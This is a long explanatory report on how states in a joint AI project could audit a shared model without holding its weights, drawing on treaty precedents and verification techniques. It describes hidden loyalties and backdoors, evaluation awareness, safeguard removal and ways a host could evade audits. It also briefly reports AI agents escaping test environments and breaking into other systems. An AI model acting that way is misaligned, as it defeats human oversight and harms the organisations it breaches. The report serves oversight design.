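# How members of a joint AI project could audit a shared model without holding its weights

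## Why a member might be refused the weights, and what it would want to check

In a joint AI project, several states pay for and build one advanced AI model together, usually to gain scale. No middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, which is the starting point of Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), and training a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) often takes thousands of specialised chips. States that pool their money and chips may be able to train one, but they then have to decide who keeps it.

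Suppose five states set up a joint AI project, and one of them, the host, stores and runs the finished model on its own territory. A close ally of the host may hold a second copy. Another member, B, has paid its full share but has no copy. Its ministries send questions to the host's machines over a network and receive answers. B also has an audit right, which means the members have agreed that it can examine the model or the project and receive the results. How useful this right is depends on what B can learn about the model without holding a copy.

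### What the weights are

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. During training, which is the expensive part, computers process vast amounts of data and adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run, copy and alter the model.

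*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) groups trained models with data and algorithms as easily shared, non-rivalrous goods, meaning that one party's use takes nothing away from another's. It contrasts them with chips, which a government can physically keep from people. A transfer of weights is harder to undo than a loan of chips, because a state that returns the file may have kept a copy and has no good way to prove that it didn't.

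Weights can leak without a break-in, even when the developer chooses who receives them. In the best-known case, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to human and technical errors as well as inadequate protection.

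### The case for few copies and the case against

The host's first concern is theft. Every additional copy of the weights means another building, staff and network to defend, and a thief needs to get into only one of them. Hurel and colleagues name state-sponsored groups and competitors as the main suspects. The host also worries that the weights could be passed on. Even if B's present government is trustworthy, the host has to consider B's contractors, other allies and next government. Finally, anyone who holds the weights can train away the model's safeguards, such as its habit of refusing to help with weapons. According to the think tank CFG, this takes little skill or money, and thousands of versions of advanced open models with every safeguard removed are already on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

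Keeping the weights with the host does not prevent all copying. In distillation, a developer trains a second model on the first model's answers, which requires only the ability to send it many questions. American security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in this way, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A distilled model is an imitation, typically a weaker one, so the argument for keeping few copies of the weights still holds. But B could use its query access for distillation, so the host has a legitimate reason to monitor B's queries.

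B's argument is about dependence, and the events of June 2026 illustrate it. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Anthropic received the order on 12 June (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and gave no details of the security concern. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. British users lost access too, although the UK AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

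The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Public access to Fable returned only after the government lifted the restrictions, 18 days later according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that the US Commerce Secretary reserved the option to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

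Those were a company's customers. A treaty would give B a legal complaint that they lacked, but it would not give B a working model while the complaint was heard. An audit right would not do so either, since B could know everything about the model and still lose access to it overnight. Proposals to split the weights among members, or to give several of them a kill switch, address that problem of control. Auditing instead helps B decide whether to rely on the model and the host while the connection is up.

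### Six doubts

B would first want to check the model's *identity*, meaning whether the model its experts tested is the one its ministries use. B's testers might approve a model in March, for example, and the host might put a cheaper one behind the same connection in April. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, say commercial developers have an incentive to do this, since the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which need not reveal anything about its design. B would still have to establish that the identifier belongs to the model answering its questions. Honest hosts also update their systems, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

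Most existing tests address doubts about *safety*, meaning whether the model is dangerous or unreliable. B's health ministry might find that the model confidently recommends wrong doses, or B's security service might find that a few well-chosen prompts get it to plan an attack on a power grid. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testers trying to find the upper limit of a model's abilities benefit from a version without the trained-in refusals. B may therefore have to ask for access to something more dangerous than the product it uses, which is what the host least wants to hand over.

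A *hidden loyalty* is a concealed tendency, trained into a model, to serve one party's interests over those of its other users. For example, B's trade ministry might get slightly too accommodating advice when preparing for talks with the host, or its defence ministry might ask for software and get code with a flaw that the host knows how to exploit. The model would perform well on every other task, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. Governments already take this possibility seriously in each other's systems. Hurel and colleagues note that the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received a mandate in 2025 that includes looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI. The mandate is evidence that the US suspects such behaviour, but it doesn't show that any has been found.

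*Diversion* means use outside the agreement. Suppose the project's founding text limits the model to civil research, but the host's intelligence service runs it at night. No test of the model would reveal this, because the weights are the same whoever uses them. B would need to see which chips did what work and for whom. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor of a company should be able to examine compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews, among other things, and B would want to examine similar evidence.

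B might also worry about *withholding*, where the host keeps a better version for itself. Anthropic at least openly announced its two tiers, Mythos for selected institutions and the more limited Fable for the public. But Brundage and colleagues expect that developers might deploy certain dangerous systems only internally, and outsiders could learn little about those by testing public products. This doubt is hard to settle because B must satisfy itself that no stronger model exists on any of the host's machines, including machines B has never heard of.

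The last doubt, *confidentiality*, concerns what the host learns about B. Queries from a foreign ministry reveal its negotiating positions. Test questions reveal what B is afraid of, and they lose their value if the host trains the model on them. Bucknall and colleagues cite a commercial example in which testers ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark. They kept back the fully held-out set because a developer that operates the connection can record whatever passes through it. Security policy adds to the problem. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards, and Sobhan reports that the company agreed, as a condition of the June settlement, to report malicious activity to the US government. Both measures are sensible, but if a host state adopted them, B would have to assume that the host was reading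 its queries.

Bucknall and colleagues state the resulting conflict in set notation. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. If these sets overlap, the parties have a privacy problem. The problem is mutual if P_E, what the evaluator wants to keep private, also overlaps with R_M, what the owner needs from the evaluator. In the joint project, the weights lie in P_M ∩ R_E whenever B needs them for a test. B's test questions lie in P_E ∩ R_M if the host insists on reading incoming queries to catch distillation.

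Holding a copy of the weights would address only some of B's concerns. It would help a good deal with identity and confidentiality, since B could run the model on its own machines, and B could test the model's safety for as long as it liked. It would not help with diversion or withholding, which concern what the host does elsewhere. Any hidden loyalty in the model would also be in B's copy.

### Four kinds of access

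With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, which B's ministries can already do. *Grey-box* access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or selected activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while working on an input). *White-box* access lets the auditor work with all the internals, including weights and activations. *Outside-the-box* access covers the model's training data, code and logs, as well as access to staff.

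Hurel and colleagues count training data and development documents as part of white-box access. For B, it is better to treat these separately from access to the weights, because a host could open its logs while guarding the weights, or the reverse, and because B would look for diversion and withholding mostly in the logs. An auditor with white-box access can examine the weights on the host's machines without taking a copy, and the more ambitious audit schemes all depend on this.

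Even companies and their regulators haven't settled how much access is enough. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access". Hurel and colleagues observe that nobody has defined the phrase, so B would be unwise to accept it in a treaty.

### Three ways to use an audit right

B could run its tests inside a secure enclave on the project's premises. An enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents not even the machine's owner should be able to read. The host loads the weights, B loads its encrypted test, and only an agreed result comes out. The hardware also gives B a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software the enclave is running. B might still worry about tampering, because the host owns the building and has physical access to the hardware.

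Alternatively, B could send national inspectors to work on the host's machines, read records and question staff. They would leave without the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for companies, with part of an audit team reading certain material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Inspectors can investigate diversion and withholding in ways that are not possible by testing the model, provided that the host gives them access to the relevant areas.

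B's third option is to delegate the checking to a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. B could use its own institute or one it shares with other members. This option has the most practice behind it. According to Hurel and colleagues, the British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The American institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and B would presumably want something firmer.

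### What counts as evidence

No joint frontier project with audit rights of this kind exists. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory that seven European states and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. It has more than €1 billion for its first phase, including €800 million from private partners, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Participating states also plan to supply 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years. The laboratory's founding principle is open science, which suggests it would not build a model that most members cannot see. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The World AI Cooperation Organisation, the subject of AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation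 body* (2026), has stated aims of cooperation and governance, not building a shared model.

Current audits of AI companies fall short of what a member that distrusts its host would need. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for such audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. Only at the highest level can an auditor rule out significant deception by the party under audit, and this is the level such a member is asking for. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. A treaty might grant access that companies refuse, but the missing audit methods would still have to be developed.

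The remaining evidence has to come from related cases, which differ in what they can establish. Treaties show what states have been willing to sign, while proposals show only what someone thought states might sign. B can't learn from either how a host behaves when compliance goes against its interests. A mathematical proof holds even if the host is dishonest, as long as its assumptions are true, but it requires an exactly stated property, and "has no hidden loyalty" has not yet been defined that precisely.

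Experiments can compare kinds of access by measuring how often auditors find a flaw that researchers have planted. But a state trying to hide a flaw might do it better than the researchers did, and the model may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Engineering trials of enclaves show that a system works, and at what size and cost, but usually between partners who wanted it to work. Research on hardware attacks does test systems against someone trying to break them. One successful attack refutes a claim of security, but the absence of published attacks is only weak evidence that a system is secure.

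The only evidence of how audits work with real secrets and reluctant owners comes from the records of safety institutes and international inspectors. The institutes have dealt mainly with companies, which have reputations and customers to protect, and not with a sovereign host. Inspectors have dealt with sovereign hosts, but much of what they checked was physical material they could count, weigh or seal, which they could not do with a file of weights.

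## What project proposals and existing treaties give a party that holds no copy

Researchers have published several plans for a joint AI project that cover votes, shareholdings and the location of data centres in detail, but contain almost nothing on how a member without the weights could check the model. To find a detailed right of inspection, B has to look at treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and at the EU's AI Act.

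### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete plan is William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). MacAskill defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but it includes a draft treaty, so readers can work out what a member would be entitled to.

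The plan has nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They hire one or more companies to build the model, and half of the project's computing power is in the US. Votes follow equity. The US holds 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, which must, among other things, not train frontier models of their own. Later investors can buy the remaining 23%.

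A simple majority settles most questions, so the US can decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four could block a decision. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea of the plan as giving other countries meaningful influence over a few decisions while the US runs the project from day to day.

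Audits are not on the list of major decisions, so the US could reject a request from B for one with its own votes. B might argue that an audit counts as enforcing the project's agreements, which is on the list, but B would then need a two-thirds majority and the US could still refuse.

The draft treaty protects the smaller founders less than the plan it is meant to spell out. It leaves out the founders' separate vote and requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision, so the eight smaller founders, with 15% between them, could no longer block anything by themselves. The US might even be able to pass a major decision alone. Companies can buy shares from the 23% but get no vote, and it is unclear from the draft whether their shares still count towards the total. If companies bought all 23% and the shares did not count, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is just over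 two-thirds.

The draft requires extensive testing of the model but does not name a tester. It also suggests that the model's governing principles should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. This would forbid a hidden loyalty, but B could not find out whether the contractor had complied. Under the draft, the project oversees its members rather than the reverse. A member that wants to train its own model above a certain size needs the project's approval and has to accept checks on what the model can do.

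The original Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, shared more information with its members. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the 1964 interim agreements gave members free access to all inventions, technical data and information. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. For some decisions, this fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share at 40%.

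MacAskill's draft keeps the weighted votes and the promise to renegotiate later but leaves out the right to technical data. The host could reasonably object to the old clause, since technical data about an AI model could include the weights. B could still ask for a narrower clause covering test results, training records and logs.

### Split weights and kill switches

The plan has two measures to stop the US from taking over the project. The first is to encrypt the weights, if this is technically feasible, and give each founder a part, so that decryption requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same text.

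Shamir (1979) set out to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them reveal it easily, while k − 1 pieces leave it "completely undetermined". He called this a (k, n) threshold scheme. The method relies on a fact about curves: two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and in general k points fix a polynomial of degree k − 1. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a polynomial

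f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Each member gets one point on the curve. Any k members can combine their points, recover the polynomial and read off s.

A small example with k = 2 shows why one piece alone is useless. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The secret is 7 and the random slope is 5, so f(x) = 7 + 5x. The first three members receive f(1) = 1, f(2) = 6 and f(3) = 0. B holds the first point. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope gives a line through that point, and all the slopes were equally likely, so B knows no more about the secret than before. If B and the second member combine their points, they find a slope of 6 − 1 = 5 and a secret of 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

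Each piece in Shamir's scheme is as long as the secret, so a project would probably encrypt the large file of weights once and split only the short key. Either way, B could learn nothing from its piece about whether the model gives wrong doses or favours the host. With nine founders and a threshold of six, B could block access to the weights only if three others also refused. A threshold of nine would let B block access alone, but one lost piece or one hostile government could then lock everybody out.

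The veto also stops being reliable once six founders agree to let the host run the model in the ordinary way, because the host's chips need the decrypted weights and the host can then keep a copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends a related method, model locking, as a way to delay or control deployment. AI chips encrypt the weights during training, and several parties may have to authorise their release together. The paper cautions that model locking does not prevent internal misuse after training.

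*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) shows that a model can run without anyone holding all of its weights. Each participant's machine holds one stage of the model, takes the activations from the previous stage, does its part of the calculation and passes the results on. Since a participant might try to collect the stages one at a time, the system keeps changing the weights. Stages from different moments do not fit together, but the complete model works exactly as before.

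If a joint project used this design from the start of training, the host could not run the model without the other members' machines. B could count how much work passed through its stage, which would be useful evidence about diversion. B could still examine only its slice of the model, and it would have to make sure that the host was not secretly running the other stages under other names.

The second device is a kill switch. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, including those in the US. MacAskill concedes that the US might not accept this. He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy its own, which would leave the American half running if the other founders destroyed theirs.

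A kill switch would give B some bargaining power, but B could not sensibly threaten to use it without knowing what the host was doing. The draft treaty includes neither the switches nor the split weights.

### Two other partnerships

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project without the US or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but too little of either to compete alone. They would pool data centres, researchers and data, and concentrate the work in a few core facilities, so some members would not host one.

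The memo leaves the founders to decide who gets the model. They could license it, run it centrally and give members access, release it openly, or combine these options. The memo recommends combining "member state oversight" with operational autonomy for the project's leaders, and suggests sharing research findings regularly. It does not propose a right for members to audit the model.

The omission is surprising because the memo describes B's doubts well when it discusses the US and China. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could copy its customers' data, hold back its best capabilities, cut off service and build its own values into the model. A bridge power that hosted the shared model could do the same to its partners. The closest they come to a reply is that members with different interests would make it hard for the project to withhold the technology from others. This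 seems plausible for open decisions about who gets access, but it doesn't help with anything the host does in secret.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US, its allies and leading AI companies. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and receive limited access. He expects the US government to make the decisions and notify or consult its partners. The computing clusters would be in the US, and American security agencies would protect them. Allies would either query the model over a network or, if security allowed, receive the weights through licensed organisations in their own countries.

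Belfield thinks that allies would still have some influence, because they could object and could always leave. He also points out that a joint project would have to share some information internally, such as when a training run will start, how long it will last, and how much computing power and which datasets it will use. This would help ease B's doubts about withholding, at least for training runs that the host acknowledges. But B's access would depend on what it negotiated before joining.

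Belfield includes outside monitoring, but mainly for other purposes. A proposed International AI Agency would oversee the partnership and the licensed organisations, and prevent those organisations from copying the model or training dangerous abilities into it. He also suggests the project could accept arms-control inspections to reassure adversaries such as China. An adversary might then have inspectors on site while an ally that had paid for the project was only consulted. B could reasonably ask for at least the same access as the adversary.

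### Special inspections by the IAEA

Belfield takes the idea for his agency from the nuclear field, where states have accepted inspection for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civil use to weapons. Its powers come from an agreement with each state, usually based on a model text from the early 1970s. Routine inspections cover places and materials that the state has declared. If the IAEA considers the state's information inadequate, paragraph 73 of the model text allows it to make a *special inspection*, which can extend to other places.

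Only the agency can ask for an inspection, though a neighbouring state can pass it intelligence. The agency must first consult the state it wants to inspect, and it needs that state's agreement to enter additional locations. If the matter is urgent, the agency's Board of Governors, a body of member states, can call on the state to act without delay, though the text sets no number of days. If the state still refuses, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council.

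The agency tried this procedure with North Korea. In 1992 the agency's measurements did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. In February 1993 the agency's director, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. North Korea refused, and the inspection never took place. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April. On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider and to comply with its agreement, but imposed no sanctions.

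The procedure made North Korea's refusal public and led to a formal finding of non-compliance within three months. That would be a long time for B, because a host could delete a file or replace a model in an afternoon, while North Korea could not easily remove the traces of past plutonium production.

The last step is also a problem if the host is a permanent member of the Security Council or has an ally that is, because that member could veto any action. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement to limit AI development rather than to share a model, has the same weakness. Its Executive Council would initially consist of the US and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

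### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives an individual member much more. Under Article IX, any member that suspects a violation can request a *challenge inspection* of any site on another member's territory. The inspectors come from the convention's organisation, the OPCW. The requesting state may send an observer, but the inspected state can refuse to admit one.

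The inspected state has no right to refuse the inspection itself. Only the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it, by deciding within 12 hours, with a three-quarters majority, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither of the two states in dispute takes part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. In MacAskill's plan, by contrast, B would have to win a vote before anything happened.

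The convention also gives the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and requires it to let the team into the site within 108 hours of arrival. A team that comes as soon as it is allowed to must therefore be let in within about five days of the notice. While the inspectors wait, they can monitor traffic leaving the site. They then have up to 84 hours for the inspection. If a state breaks its obligations, the members' conference can suspend its rights, recommend collective measures and bring a grave case to the UN.

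B could not copy the rules on access unchanged. Under *managed access*, a state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computer systems. A chemical inspector can often manage without the computers, because a sample from a pipe may be enough, but B would be there to inspect the computers themselves. A more useful rule requires a state that withholds full access to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way.

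No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. The right to request one may have deterred some violations, but it also seems likely that governments consider a request too hostile toward a country they need for other things. B would have the same difficulty with its host, so regular audits that don't require an accusation would be easier to use.

### Euratom

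The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, is a closer match for a joint project than either of these arms-control regimes. Its members set it up in 1957 to develop nuclear energy together. Under Article 86 of the treaty, the Community owns the special fissile material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) in its members' civil programmes, and the members and their companies have the right to use it. MacAskill's draft makes the joint organisation the owner of the models. In both cases, someone other than the legal owner has physical possession, so the owner needs a way to check.

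Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission. Article 81 gives them access at all times to all places, data and people connected with the nuclear material, as far as their task requires. If someone blocks an inspection, the Commission can ask the President of the European Court of Justice for an order to enforce it, and the President must decide within three days. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. Once either order is issued, the state concerned must ensure that the inspectors get access.

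The Commission can sanction a company, in order of severity, by issuing a warning, withdrawing financial or technical help, placing the company under outside administration for up to four months, or taking away its nuclear material. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration. If a state ignores a Commission directive to end an infringement, the Commission or another member concerned can take that state directly to the Court.

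These rules work because the members already accept a common court and depend on each other in many other ways. A project that included the US, for instance, would have no such court. Article 84 also makes a large exception to Euratom's inspections, which do not cover material that is being processed for defence or is in a military establishment. If a joint AI treaty copied this exception, the host could stop B from checking for diversion by moving the model to a military site, where diversion would be most worrying.

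### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the first of these laws written for AI models. Its Article 92, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model. It can check whether the developer has complied with the law if requests for information have not produced enough, and it can investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission must first consult a board of member states, but a single state can't demand an evaluation.

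The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific than the promise of "sufficient access" in the EU's code of practice. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure hosting the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while using it, and demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

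To keep evaluations confidential, the Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. B would want the same rule for its test questions, but it would still need some way to check that the host had complied.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether they have had contracts with that or any other developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert's independence or qualifications but cannot veto the evaluation. The Commission sets a deadline in each request for access.

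A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market on the basis of an apparent violation, before it opens formal proceedings. These powers are a strong threat to a company that wants to sell in Europe, but they would matter much less to a host state that ran the model for its own ministries and had no European sales.

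The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the host kept a better version for its own researchers, it could claim this exemption, so B could not use such a law to settle its doubts about withholding.

The same exemption is at issue in the first enforcement cases. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

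By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had not announced any use of its clear legal right to examine a model's weights, and there is no public record yet of a developer complying or refusing.

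### Clauses for an audit right

B could use these texts to assemble a workable right to audit. It would need clauses on what triggers an audit, what the auditors can see, how quickly they get access, who receives the results and what happens if the host refuses.

Most *triggers* should be automatic, so that B doesn't have to accuse anyone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends three triggers for internal reports in a US government project: a regular interval such as every quarter, a set increase in computing power, and the model gaining any ability on an agreed list. For the second, it cites AI companies' testing rules. The threshold for retesting was a twofold increase in effective compute (a measure that also counts better algorithms) at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic, and sixfold at Google DeepMind. B should add a fourth trigger, any replacement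 of the model its ministries use, because of its doubts about the model's identity.

B would also need the right to demand an extra audit, with a blocking rule like the one for chemical inspections. In a project of five states, excluding B and the host would leave three votes, and blocking the audit by a three-quarters majority would require all three. A host with one close ally in the project could not stop an audit if the other two members stayed neutral.

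The EU regulation is the best starting point for *scope* because it explicitly lists the weights, code and infrastructure. It needs additions to cover diversion and withholding. B can investigate these only if it sees records of which chips did what work, including work at military sites and on models that the host describes as research. The host will want to protect some secrets, and the treaty could allow this if the host answers the auditors' question in another way.

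The *deadline* should be hours or days, but even the five days for a chemical inspection would give a dishonest host enough time to swap models. The treaty should therefore oblige the host to preserve the current model and its logs as soon as B gives notice. Without a technical way to verify this, B would have to trust the host to comply.

*Reporting* needs its own clause because an audit can take place without B learning the result. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, reports of dangerous abilities go to the project's board, the US executive branch and internal teams. That makes sense for a national project but would leave an ally uninformed. B should receive the findings at the same time as the host. The host could have a few days to remove details that would help someone steal or copy the model, but it should not be allowed to change the conclusions. As in reports on challenge inspections,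 the auditors should also describe how much access they received and how far the host cooperated.

The remedy is the hardest part, because the host has the model and B does not. A referral to the Security Council may produce no action, and a fine only works if someone can collect it. B would do better with measures that don't need the host's cooperation. The treaty could treat a refusal as a failed audit and allow members to stop their payments and withdraw their chips and staff until the host gives access. Next, the host could lose its vote on deploying new versions. If the project has split keys or kill switches, members could use them as a last resort. If a report were two weeks late, B would be very unlikely to shut down a model its own hospitals relied on. The host would know that, so the smaller penalties would probably matter more in practice.

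## What can be proved about a model one cannot see

A clause requiring the host to preserve the current model is of little use if B can't tell whether the host complied. B can check this with little effort using cryptography. Proving that each answer came from the preserved model takes more effort, and some of B's other doubts can't be settled by proof, even for an auditor who has the weights.

### Committing to one set of weights

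A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The common standard SHA-256 returns 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the file contains one sentence or a trillion weights. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string.

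The host can therefore hash the weights on the day of an audit and give B the result. B learns practically nothing about the model from the 64 characters, but the host can no longer present another file as the audited one. If B's inspectors return a year later, they can hash the stored file again and compare the two results. They need to trust the computer that does the hashing, because a rigged one could display the old string.

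A variant called a Merkle tree allows checks on parts of the file. The host cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the results together in pairs until one string is left. The host can later reveal one piece and show that the piece belongs to the committed file without revealing the rest.

Legitimate updates change the hash too, so the host would have to make a new commitment for every version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three difficulties for states that want to evaluate each other's models: getting the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having evaluations that work. A hash helps with the first, but B still needs evidence that the stored file produced the answers its ministries receive.

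### Recomputing sampled answers

The obvious check is to rerun the committed weights on a query that one of B's ministries sent. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random, favouring high scores. Computers generate these random picks from a starting number called a seed, so the same weights, query, settings and seed should produce the same answer.

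In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers depends on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the software always took the highest-scoring token.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, tolerates this noise. Let ℓᵢ be the model's score for token i, T the setting that controls how random the output is, and gᵢ the random number that the seed assigns to the token. The software picks the token with the largest value of

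zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The auditor recomputes these values and subtracts the z of the token the host reported from the largest z. The difference is zero if the two sides agree. Rounding produces a few small differences, and a different model produces many large ones. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a copy with weights rounded to 4 bits. Subtler changes were harder to find. On one model, a slightly raised T was hard to detect when the honest comparison runs came from two types of chip.

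The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for this. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that the customer of a closed model lacks the weights, the seed and any hidden instructions that the provider adds to the query. B could instead use a separate machine on the host's premises, which would load the committed weights, rerun sampled queries and report only how well the answers matched. Both sides would have to trust that machine, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard for rival states. B should also help choose the seed, because otherwise the host could try many seeds and send the answer it liked best.

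*TOPLOC* (2025) uses activations instead. The provider stores a compact fingerprint of them with each answer, and a third party reruns the model to check whether the fingerprint matches. Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider could write any text, run the right model over it afterwards and obtain a perfect fingerprint; a shared seed prevents this.

If no rerun is possible, B could collect answers from the committed model under supervision and later test whether the answers its ministries get follow the same statistical pattern. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tried such an audit on commercial services. The audit stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services and detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. It involves scoring the answers locally, so if the model is secret, B would probably have to do that on site as well.

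*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that an ordinary user can run without inside access, but it shows only whether a model has changed since an earlier date. An alarm would be a reason to look closer but would not prove dishonesty, since honest providers also have accidents. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that made answers markedly worse for weeks before anyone found it.

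A host that recognises B's test prompts can send those to the approved model and everything else to a different one. B should therefore pick its samples from real traffic after the answers have arrived, when the host can no longer change them.

### Proofs without the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, the host can prove a statement such as "I hold weights that match this commitment, and running them on this query gives this answer". B checks the proof on its own computer, so it needs no trusted machine on the host's premises. B learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

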